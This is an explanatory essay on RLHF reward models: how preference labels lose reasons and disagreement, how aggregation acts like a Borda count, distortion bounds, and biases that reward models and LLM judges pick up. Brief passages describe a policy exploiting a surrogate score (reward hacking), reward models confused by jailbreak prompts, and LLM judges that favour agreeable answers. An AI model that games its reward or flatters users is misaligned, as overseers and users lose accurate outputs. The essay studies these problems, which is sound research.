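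Economists usually use a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to justify putting preferences on a single scale. The theorem assumes that people can rank any two options or call them equal, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences did not meet this condition.

Even when an interface lets people refuse to choose, their refusals may not reach the training data. Participants in the Knox study could answer "same" or "can't tell", but the researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers. Some people who gave that answer may have been unsure which option was better, and their answers can't be distinguished from those of people who found the options incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behavioral data cannot reveal a person's values when the person finds the options incomparable, because there is no preference to reveal.

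### Reasons, context and second thoughts

A label also omits the judge's reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one thing is better than another. People usually arrive at a preference through "thick" concepts such as honesty, humor or beauty, which both describe and evaluate a thing. In their account, a person evaluates the options under several concepts, weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides, but a comparison label records only the decision.

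Of the two summaries of the wedding post, A covered more and B made no errors. One judge might choose A because coverage always matters most, while another might choose it because the particular error seemed harmless. Their labels are identical, but the judges will disagree about a long summary of a medical question that gets the dose wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a model that omits a person's reasons is unlikely to extend their preferences to new cases in ways they would endorse. This may be too pessimistic for large datasets. If the data contain enough pairs in which coverage and accuracy conflict, with errors of varying seriousness, a network can learn much of the difference between these two judges. It can't learn how they differ on conflicts that rarely appear in the data.

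The model also leaves out the setting of a judgment. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert points out that how options are displayed influences choices, and that preferences shift as a person labels many examples in a row, although the training formula treats every label as independent. Judgments also depend on the question asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that labelers usually judge a particular kind of goodness, such as how well a reply follows instructions, and not whether the reply is good for the user overall.

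People also change their minds, as the OpenAI researchers did when they discussed summaries. The standard training loss gives a judgment made in five seconds the same weight as one made in ten minutes, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor models of human choice that give more weight to decisions made after longer thought.

### What does a preference over behavior report?

In robotics and games, labelers often compare short clips of behavior instead of texts. Developers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward earned during the clip. Knox and colleagues question this assumption with the example of a car near a brick wall. One clip shows the car speeding toward the wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has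 happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

The researchers propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behavior falls short of the best available. When chance plays no part,

$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\big[\text{partial return}+V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best possible behavior would earn from that point on. Say a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 5. The first car starts in safety, with a value of 0, and ends in a position worth −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts in a position worth −5, because a scrape is the best it can hope for. It pays the 5 and ends in safety, so its regret is 0.

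To test this idea, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's online labor marketplace and taught them to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Partial return predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.62 and regret with 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability assigned to a participant's actual choice was 54% for partial return, 57% for regret and 50% for guessing. Regret predicts people's choices better, but both models leave most of the variation in individual choices unexplained.

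The choice of model also affected the rewards the researchers could recover. With small sets of preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model did. With large sets, both models did well, though the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those comparisons, the partial-return model led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

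The partial-return model has another weakness in tasks that can end early. Under this model, comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish two reward functions that differ by a constant at every step, even if the two functions have different best policies. For example, if each step of a journey has a reward of -1, the best policy is to reach the destination quickly. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it 1, and the best policy is then to never reach the destination. Rafailov and colleagues showed that in the standard language-model problem, by contrast, adding a constant to every score for a prompt does no harm.

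Labels for chatbots mostly avoid this problem because people compare complete replies to the same prompt. Knox and colleagues show that, when chance plays no part, the two preference models make the same predictions for clips that share a starting point and run to the end of the task. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds that the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either preference model. The problem reappears when labelers judge part of a long task, such as one hour of an AI agent's work on a week-long project. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that many projects collect real human preferences and assume that these preferences reflect partial return.

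### When one number is enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks without sharp practical or moral dilemmas. People buying groceries know roughly how to trade quality against cost, and people planning a trip know roughly how to trade time against comfort. Their preferences in these settings are complete, or nearly so, and a single number can represent them. If the system optimizing that number also has a limited job, mistakes in the number will do limited damage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most RLHF so far fits this description, with reward models that score a reply in its context on a narrow question.

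Summarizing a Reddit post probably fits as well, but advising someone on whether to emigrate does not. The surrogate must score one answer above the other, and optimization can make the higher-scoring answer nearly certain even when the gap is small, so nearly everyone who asked would get the same advice.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing hard choices with several scores or with ranges instead of single numbers. They also suggest aligning general assistants with norms suited to their role, rather than with anyone's preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that such norms can be incommensurable too. A good assistant should be both honest and kind, but its role doesn't always settle which matters more. This seems right, but a system with separate scores for honesty and kindness can at least detect the conflict and ask the user.

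### Models that beat their judges

The case for distillation starts with human inconsistency. Goldberg (1970) observed in *Man Versus Model of Man* that boredom, fatigue or distraction may lead an expert to give different answers to the same case. A model of the expert produces the same answer every time. If the expert's general approach is sound, a model that captures it without the lapses might be more accurate than the expert.

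Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using the patient's 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Goldberg then measured how well the psychologists and their models matched those diagnoses.

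The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the models of them, and 25 of the 29 models did better than the person they were modeling. Goldberg also fitted models to only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, and the models still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

Psychologists analyze such results with the lens model equation. Rescale the judgments and the true outcomes so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Next, fit two linear regressions on the same cues (here the 11 scores), one to predict the outcomes and the other to predict the judgments. The judge's accuracy $r$, meaning the correlation between judgments and outcomes, is then

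$$r=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcomes and their linear predictions. It measures how well a linear formula can predict the world.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judgments and their linear predictions. It measures how well a linear formula can predict the judge.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the world does.
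- $C$ is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, which are the parts that the linear formulas miss. It is high when the judge's departures from the formula are well founded.

The equation has only two terms because the residuals of a linear regression are uncorrelated with any linear combination of the cues. The predictions have standard deviations $R_e$ and $R_s$, so they contribute $G R_e R_s$, and the residuals contribute the rest.

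Replacing the judge with the linear model sets $R_s$ to 1 and removes the second term, so the model's accuracy is $G R_e$. Whether the model is more accurate than the judge depends largely on $C$. If $R_e=0.7$, $R_s=0.8$ and $G=0.9$, the model's accuracy is $0.9\times0.7=0.63$. For the judge, the first term is $0.63\times0.8=0.504$ and the second is about $0.43C$. The judge's accuracy is therefore about 0.55 when $C=0.1$ and 0.72 when $C=0.5$, and it equals the model's when $C$ is about 0.29.

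Goldberg's figures give a direct estimate of how much knowledge the models left out. For the typical psychologist, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was only 0.08. An $R_s$ below 1 can come from inconsistency or from a nonlinear rule applied consistently, such as worrying only when two scores are both high. If that rule were sound, $C$ would be higher.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists cancels much of their random error. The average rating had an $R_s$ of 0.89, and its $C$ rose to 0.13. Its accuracy was 0.35, slightly better than the 0.33 of a linear model fitted to it. So the residuals were mostly noise, but they contained some knowledge that averaging made visible. They contained considerable knowledge at one of the seven hospitals and clinics in the study, where $C$ was 0.19 and $G$ only 0.24. The typical psychologist there had an accuracy of 0.20, compared with 0.13 for the model.

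### What did the models capture?

A model that beats its judge may not have captured the judge's expertise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) tested this by comparing models of judges with linear models whose weights came from no judge. Some of these had weights of random size, with only the direction of each cue's effect set in advance, and others gave every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome in five datasets, the first of which is Goldberg's.

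| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses under an artificial rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

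The model beat the judge in all five cases, but random weights beat the model in three of them, and equal weights beat it in all five. The models therefore succeeded mainly because they applied reasonable weights consistently. The particular weights learned from the judges added little or nothing.

Dawes credits experts with choosing the cues and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome. He describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a set of features, and rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did. Dawes's explanation is that people are good at selecting and coding information but poor at combining it.

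In RLHF, a comparison label records a labeler's overall verdict, and the network has to learn which features matter. If Dawes is right, developers are collecting the weaker part of human judgment, which is combining information, and discarding the stronger part, which is knowing what features to look for. But labelers find comparisons easier than long forms, and whether the same pattern holds for judgments of text is an open question.

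Models also outperform judges on average across a much larger set of studies. The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled almost 320,000 judgments from 259 task environments in 78 papers. Accuracy averaged 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for their models, while $C$ averaged only 0.05. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different collection of 249 environments from 86 papers.

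Those averages probably make the models look better than they are. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy as $G R_e$ instead of testing the models on new cases. They also assumed that $C$ was zero in the many laboratory papers that didn't report it. $C$ averaged 0.03 when experimenters supplied the cues and 0.13 when judges had to find or infer them. The models' advantage was also smaller when judges were experts, when they could learn the task, and when the cues overlapped. Someone who reads a short story gets no list of cues, so judging stories is closer to the conditions in which human judges do best compared with the models.

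The results can also depend on how the researcher prepares the cues. Dawes knew of one published exception to the models' success, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, several of which had very lopsided distributions, and refitted the models. This time 72% of the models beat their officers.

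### From fixed cases to produced cases

A reward model is a neural network that reads the whole text, so it can learn nonlinear rules that a regression on 11 scores would miss. That should leave less knowledge in its residuals. But most text has no equivalent of a diagnosis or a grade for checking whether the model is more accurate than its judge. The closest substitute is the verdict the judge would reach after careful thought. A reward model that averages over thousands of hasty labels could match those verdicts better than any single label does, much as Goldberg's models matched the diagnoses.

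The psychologists' studies support that hope for cases that already exist. The patients did not shape their profiles to get a particular diagnosis, and even the new cases on which Goldberg tested the models came from the same hospitals and clinics. Held-out comparisons test a reward model in the same way. But in training, a policy produces new outputs because they score well.

The robustness that Dawes found does not carry over to that situation. Suppose outputs vary in two independent qualities, $X$ and $Y$, with the same spread. Readers value $X+2Y$, but the surrogate scores $2X+Y$. On a fixed set of outputs the two correlate at 0.80, as Dawes calculates for these weights, so the surrogate ranks outputs fairly well even though its weights are backwards. But if a policy can divide ten units of effort between $X$ and $Y$, it maximizes the surrogate's score by putting all ten into $X$. The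 value to readers is then 10, the lowest of any division, while putting all ten into $Y$ would have given them 20.

Rare mistakes also become more serious when a model is used as a training target. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, even though it was more accurate than clinicians overall. That may have been a poor reason for a hospital with a fixed stream of patients to drop the formula, but it is a much better reason to distrust a training target. Suppose one output in a thousand has a defect that lowers its value by five standard deviations, and a surrogate matches a perfect judge except that it misses this defect. Its correlation with the judge is still about 0.99. A policy trained against the surrogate could produce the defect in every output without losing any reward, and would tend to do so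 if the defect raised the score.

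## What happens to disagreement when many raters become one score?

Developers usually pool labels from many people. Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair of answers favor A. The raters may all be hesitant, each choosing A 60% of the time, or they may be divided, with 60% always choosing A and the rest always choosing B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same score gap between A and B in both cases, ln(0.6/0.4) or about 0.41, because the training loss depends only on the overall win rate.

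The difference between hesitant and divided raters matters once developers optimize against the score, because optimization can make a model almost always give the answer that even a modest majority prefers. Hesitant raters lose little, since they only slightly prefer one answer to the other. In the divided population, 40% of people then almost always get the answer they would reject.

Suppose 60% of labels favor A over B. The raters could be hesitant, each choosing A with probability 0.6, or divided, with 60% always choosing A and 40% always choosing B. If each person labels one pair, each label favors A with probability 0.6 in both populations, so no analysis of the labels can tell them apart. Hiring more raters only measures the 60% more precisely. Asking each person twice could separate the populations, because hesitant raters who judged afresh would repeat their first choice 52% of the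 time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), while divided raters would repeat it every time.

### Fitting one score amounts to a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is usually hidden context. The paper proves that fitting one set of Bradley–Terry scores to labels affected by hidden context ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the others. The proof assumes that developers choose pairs uniformly at random, have unlimited labels, and can give each answer any score.

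The reason is visible in the training loss. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who choose $a$ over $b$. At the best fit the slope of the loss is zero, which requires, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)=\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)$$

The left side is the answer's actual win rate summed over its rivals, and the right side is the total its score predicts. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher actual total.

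Someone who asks for comments on a poem could get blunt criticism, gentle criticism or vague praise. Suppose 60% of raters rank these replies blunt, gentle, vague, and 40% rank them gentle, vague, blunt. Blunt criticism beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. Gentle criticism beats blunt criticism 40% of the time and vague praise every time, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score. If the developers had left out vague praise, blunt criticism would have come first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers raters compared them with.

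Gentle criticism is a reasonable compromise here, since everyone ranks it first or second. But the best-fitting scores predict that raters prefer blunt criticism to gentle criticism 42% of the time, when they actually prefer it 60% of the time. No set of scores could reproduce all three win rates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that a single set of scores can reproduce comparison data only if the data have a special structure.

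*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair. But the "majority" for each pair is then only the preference of whichever rater the developers happened to ask.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts also give raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who favor blunt criticism pretended to prefer vague praise to gentle criticism, gentle criticism's average would fall to 40% and blunt criticism would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a proposed learning method, Median-of-MLEs, that approximately removes the incentive to misreport.

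### When the worse answer wins

Votes also leave out how much each person cares. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the vote, but its average value is $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, while B's is $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times1=0.70$.

Let each user choose by the Boltzmann model, picking A with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_A-u_B))$, where $\beta$ is the user's sensitivity to differences in value.

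| Sensitivity $\beta$ | A's share among the 60% | A's share among the 40% | A's share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% |

At $\beta=1$, users who care a great deal choose their favorite much more consistently than users who barely care, so the vote reflects strength of preference. At $\beta=20$, nearly everyone picks their favorite. The 40% who prefer B can't outvote the majority even by choosing B every time, so A wins. The winner changes from B to A at about $\beta=16$. In a divided population, more reliable raters can therefore produce a worse result.

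Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students with college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money. The researchers also prove that when raters never make mistakes, no learning method can always recover the ranking by average value, even from unlimited comparisons.

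*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) explains that single comparisons from many users reveal the average of $\sigma(\beta(u_A-u_B))$, but the ranking depends on the average of $u_A-u_B$. Because $\sigma$ is nonlinear, these averages can favor different answers. Repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task reveal how often that user prefers A and, if $\beta$ is known, the user's value of $u_A-u_B$. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking must detect.

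But the repeats must be independent, and a person who remembers an earlier answer will probably give it again. Existing data also contain far too few answers per person. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Calling B the better answer assumes that we can add values across people. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under the theorem, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The sum requires a common scale, on which one unit of utility counts the same for everyone.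 Siththaranjan and colleagues add that favoring people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A small group with very strong dislikes would gain a lot of influence.

### How much average value can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as the ratio of the best possible policy's average utility to that of the policy a training method produces, assuming unlimited comparisons and utilities between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations of users. When the method must keep its policy within some KL divergence of the starting policy, the best policy must obey the same limit. In the example above at $\beta=20$, a method that always chose A would have a ratio of $0.70/0.36$, or 1.94, for that population.

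They studied RLHF alongside two alternatives. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and in their setting it has the same distortion as RLHF. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. The bounds use the quantity

$$D=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

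which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At most $D^2$, and at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without limit under some ways of choosing pairs |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least $D$ | At least $D$ |

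If a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. Nash learning then guarantees at least $1/2.34$ of the best achievable average utility, while RLHF without a KL limit guarantees only about $1/5.5$.

The limit of $D$ comes from populations in which a few people care a great deal. Suppose $\beta=4.6$ and there are many possible answers, one of them special. 2.3% of users value the special answer at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The strong preferences of the few balance the weak preferences of the many, so every pair of answers splits the votes evenly. The special answer's average value is 0.023, compared with 0.010 for the others, but the votes don't distinguish it, so even the best method can do no better than choosing at random.

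RLHF's exponential losses have a different cause. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the starting policy almost never gives. The reward model's scores for two common answers then depend almost entirely on how often each beats the rare answer, rather than on how they compare with each other. The KL limit keeps the policy from producing the rare answer, so the policy must choose between the two common ones using scores that may rank them wrongly. Developers usually collect comparisons of the policy's own outputs, which should reduce the mismatch between the answers compared and the answers the policy gives. It is an open question whether RLHF's distortion is still exponential in that case.

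A worst-case bound shows how much some population could lose, but a typical population may lose less. At $\beta=20$ the bound for Nash learning is about 10, but in the 60–40 example the loss is only 1.94. Nash learning does no better than RLHF there, because with two answers both choose the majority's favorite. At $\beta=4.6$ both methods choose B and lose nothing. These losses are also ratios, which can make a small absolute loss look large. In the population with one special answer, picking the wrong answer loses only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

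Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, with each person always choosing the coffee they had rated higher. The worst-case bound is infinite under these conditions. For each of six overlapping groups, including the full sample and groups defined by age or coffee expertise, they compared Nash learning with the best fixed mix of coffees for that group. On average, the worst-off group's distortion ratio was 1.28.

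That is far from infinite, but the experiment limited the possible damage by requiring every policy to stay fairly close to an even mix of the four coffees. More worryingly, the even mix had a worst-group ratio of 1.12. Training on everyone's pooled comparisons raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than no training would have. The experiment did not test RLHF or DPO.

### Do surrogates match people less well where raters differ?

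Most preference datasets have too few labels per item to show how widely people disagree. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 judgments on answers to 50 open-ended prompts. For 750 answers, 25 people each gave a quality rating from 1 to 5. For 500 pairs of answers, 25 people each said which was better and by how much, or that the two were similar. The researchers then compared the average human judgment with scores from six reward models and four LLM judges.

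The most disputed answers are those whose 25 ratings have the highest entropy, meaning people spread their ratings most evenly over the scale. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings.

| Answers included | Reward models | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Most disputed 16% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Most disputed 12% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Most disputed 8% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
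| Most disputed 4% | −0.07 | 0.07 |

The direct comparisons show a similar drop. The best reward model's correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.17 on the 65% of pairs that divided people most. The correlation for OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted to judge overall quality, fell from 0.24 to 0.03 on those pairs.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that surrogates are less well calibrated where people disagree. This may be true, but some of the drop in correlation would occur even if the surrogates' errors were no larger there. Answers that divide people tend to have middling average scores, and a correlation shrinks when scores vary less. If the human averages were half as spread out, a correlation of 0.33 would fall to about 0.17 with errors of the same size. The most disputed 4% is also just 30 answers, so its correlations are very uncertain.

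The result also depends on how disagreement is measured. When the researchers instead ranked answers by the share of people who did not give the most common rating, the reward models' correlation was 0.36 on the 120 most disputed answers and 0.38 on the 30 most disputed, slightly higher than on the full set.

The experiment also can't show whether a surrogate represents disagreement. A reward model that matched the average rating perfectly would give a 3 both to an answer that everyone found mediocre and to one that half the raters loved and half hated.

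### When disagreement is error

Sometimes developers should average out disagreement. Averaging helped with Goldberg's psychologists, for example, because each patient had one true diagnosis. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for fitted scores. Suppose each rater's value for an answer is the answer's average plus an independent random deviation, drawn from the same distribution for every answer. Then, apart from some unusual distributions, one fitted score ranks the answers correctly by average value. Disagreement caused by careless clicks and passing moods may come close to meeting this condition.

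A second study by Brodkey and colleagues illustrates the difference between taste and error. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of people and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. Two were wrong, and the simulated people rarely liked them best. Serving all six answers equally often gave a worst-group ratio of 1.74, and Nash learning on the pooled comparisons lowered it to 1.36. For the coffees, where there was no right answer, pooling had raised the worst-off group's ratio above that of an even mix. The sky study used no human raters, but the contrast makes sense because pooling helps when people share a standard that some answers clearly fail.

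The proof doesn't cover errors that favor particular answers. A confident, well-written falsehood will fool more raters than a clumsy one, and averaging their ratings preserves the mistake. Giving each rater a personal reward model would preserve it too. Giving raters more time, expertise or evidence might correct it.

Discussion can help separate error from a real difference in values. The OpenAI researchers mostly came to agree after discussing their judgments of summaries, which suggests that many of their first disagreements were oversights. But two people who want different kinds of comments on their poems have no reason to converge.

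### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ is then

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is itself a special case of a reward model that predicts distributions.

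The researchers tested the idea on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data has no information about which standard applied to each label. The researchers then had reward models score pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A standard model trained on all the labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying which reply was more helpful.

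The distributional models detected the mixture. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the labels were all about helpfulness, 77% when they were all about harmlessness, and only 53% when they were mixed. But detecting disagreement did not by itself make the model safer. The version with fixed score levels preferred the harmful reply 32% of the time when the researchers used its average score, and 13% when they used a score near the bottom of its predicted range. The change did not reduce its accuracy on helpfulness, which was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. These results cover only the reward models' choices, since the researchers did not train a chatbot against these models.

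A wide spread of scores still doesn't show whether raters are hesitant or divided, because Siththaranjan and colleagues treat a person's random errors as hidden context, so either can produce the same spread. The formula also draws the two answers' scores independently, although a rater who dislikes long answers will mark down both if both are long.

### Giving different people different scores

Developers need several linked choices from the same person to learn who prefers what. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that two-way comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. Many methods instead record which user gave each label.

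*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model scores the two replies about equally and satisfies neither user. The paper's method infers each user's preferences from that user's earlier comparisons. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes several recent methods that assume a small number of shared factors explain most differences between people. A network might learn features such as formality and length from everyone's data and estimate how much weight each user puts on them. This takes far fewer labels than training a separate reward model for each person, but it misses any preference that the shared features don't cover.

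Brodkey and colleagues personalize by group, learning a single policy that gives different groups different mixes of answers. Their method needs only one comparison per user and the user's group memberships. On the coffee ratings, it lowered the average worst-group ratio from 1.28 to 1.08, better than the untrained even mix. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so groups chosen without that knowledge might help less. They prove that when group membership is uninformative about preferences, no method can improve on the worst-case bound of $D$. When nearly everyone in a group shares a favorite answer and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

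Reward models still have trouble with individual preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests them on pairs of replies, one that follows a particular user's stated criteria and one that violates them. The best existing model picked the right reply 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even an accurate personal score can give a user too much of what they prefer. Someone asking about a medicine may reasonably choose the tone of the reply, but the correct dose doesn't depend on their preferences. A label on the whole answer reflects their opinion of both, so a reward model that learns a user's taste from such labels can also learn the user's mistakes.

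## What preferences does the surrogate add that its raters never had?

Besides copying its raters' mistakes, a surrogate picks up preferences that no rater expressed. Raters may share a bias unrelated to the question they were asked, and the surrogate learns it as if it were part of their answer. If the answers raters liked happen to share a feature, such as bulleted lists, the surrogate may learn to reward the feature itself. A surrogate built from a pretrained language model also keeps some of that model's preferences from before any labels were collected. Clearer instructions to raters might reduce a shared bias, but they can't remove a preference that came from the base model.

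### Raters' biases, copied faithfully

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four face images and then rate how attractive each face was. Participants were told that every image was AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The researchers compared only the real photographs with each other, since these should be about equally realistic. Participants tended to rank faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge only image quality, and the effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Because the same people gave both the rankings and the attractiveness ratings, a flattering photograph might have raised both, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the face from the effect of the photograph.

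The researchers then tested whether reward models for images had the same bias. They used an editing network to vary 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 portraits, producing 16,000 images. For four of five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness affected the score more than any other attribute, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.68 between the strength of the edit and the score. CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, did not show this pattern. Several of the reward models are built from CLIP, so the bias probably came from the preference data. The fifth reward model, ImageReward, had a correlation of only 0.30. Its rating instructions stressed fidelity and matching the prompt instead of personal taste, which fits the explanation that reward models copy the bias from their raters.

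Mannering and colleagues also tried a correction that adjusts each score in proportion to the face's predicted attractiveness. For HPSv3, a recent image reward model, it lowered the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09 on images from one generator. Across 20 combinations of reward model and generator, the remaining correlation never exceeded 0.11. But the method only works on a bias that someone has already noticed and can measure, and developers would need to switch it off when a user asks for an attractive face.

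### A correlation mistaken for a reason

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used preference dataset. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could detect only lists would fit these labels best by giving answers with lists an extra reward of $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, or about 0.64. The raters may have chosen those answers because they were more complete. A real reward model can learn to detect completeness too, but lists are much easier to detect. Where the two nearly always occur together, the training loss is about the same whichever one the model rewards.

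The researchers had a language model rewrite answers so that mainly one feature changed, to separate that feature from whatever usually accompanies it. They tested length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. Rewriting also introduces stray changes, so they had the model rewrite each altered answer again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

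Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of these pairs. On average, a feature's presence correlated at 0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50% each. In the training data, answers with jargon beat answers without it only 54.4% of the time, so a slight tendency in the labels had become a strong preference in the model.

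Some apparent biases turned out to be human preferences. The reward models chose lists about as often as people did, and the more agreeable answer slightly less often. But the LLM judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Biases also vary between surrogates. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a bias toward long answers in three of the four judges it tested, but not in Skywork. It warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

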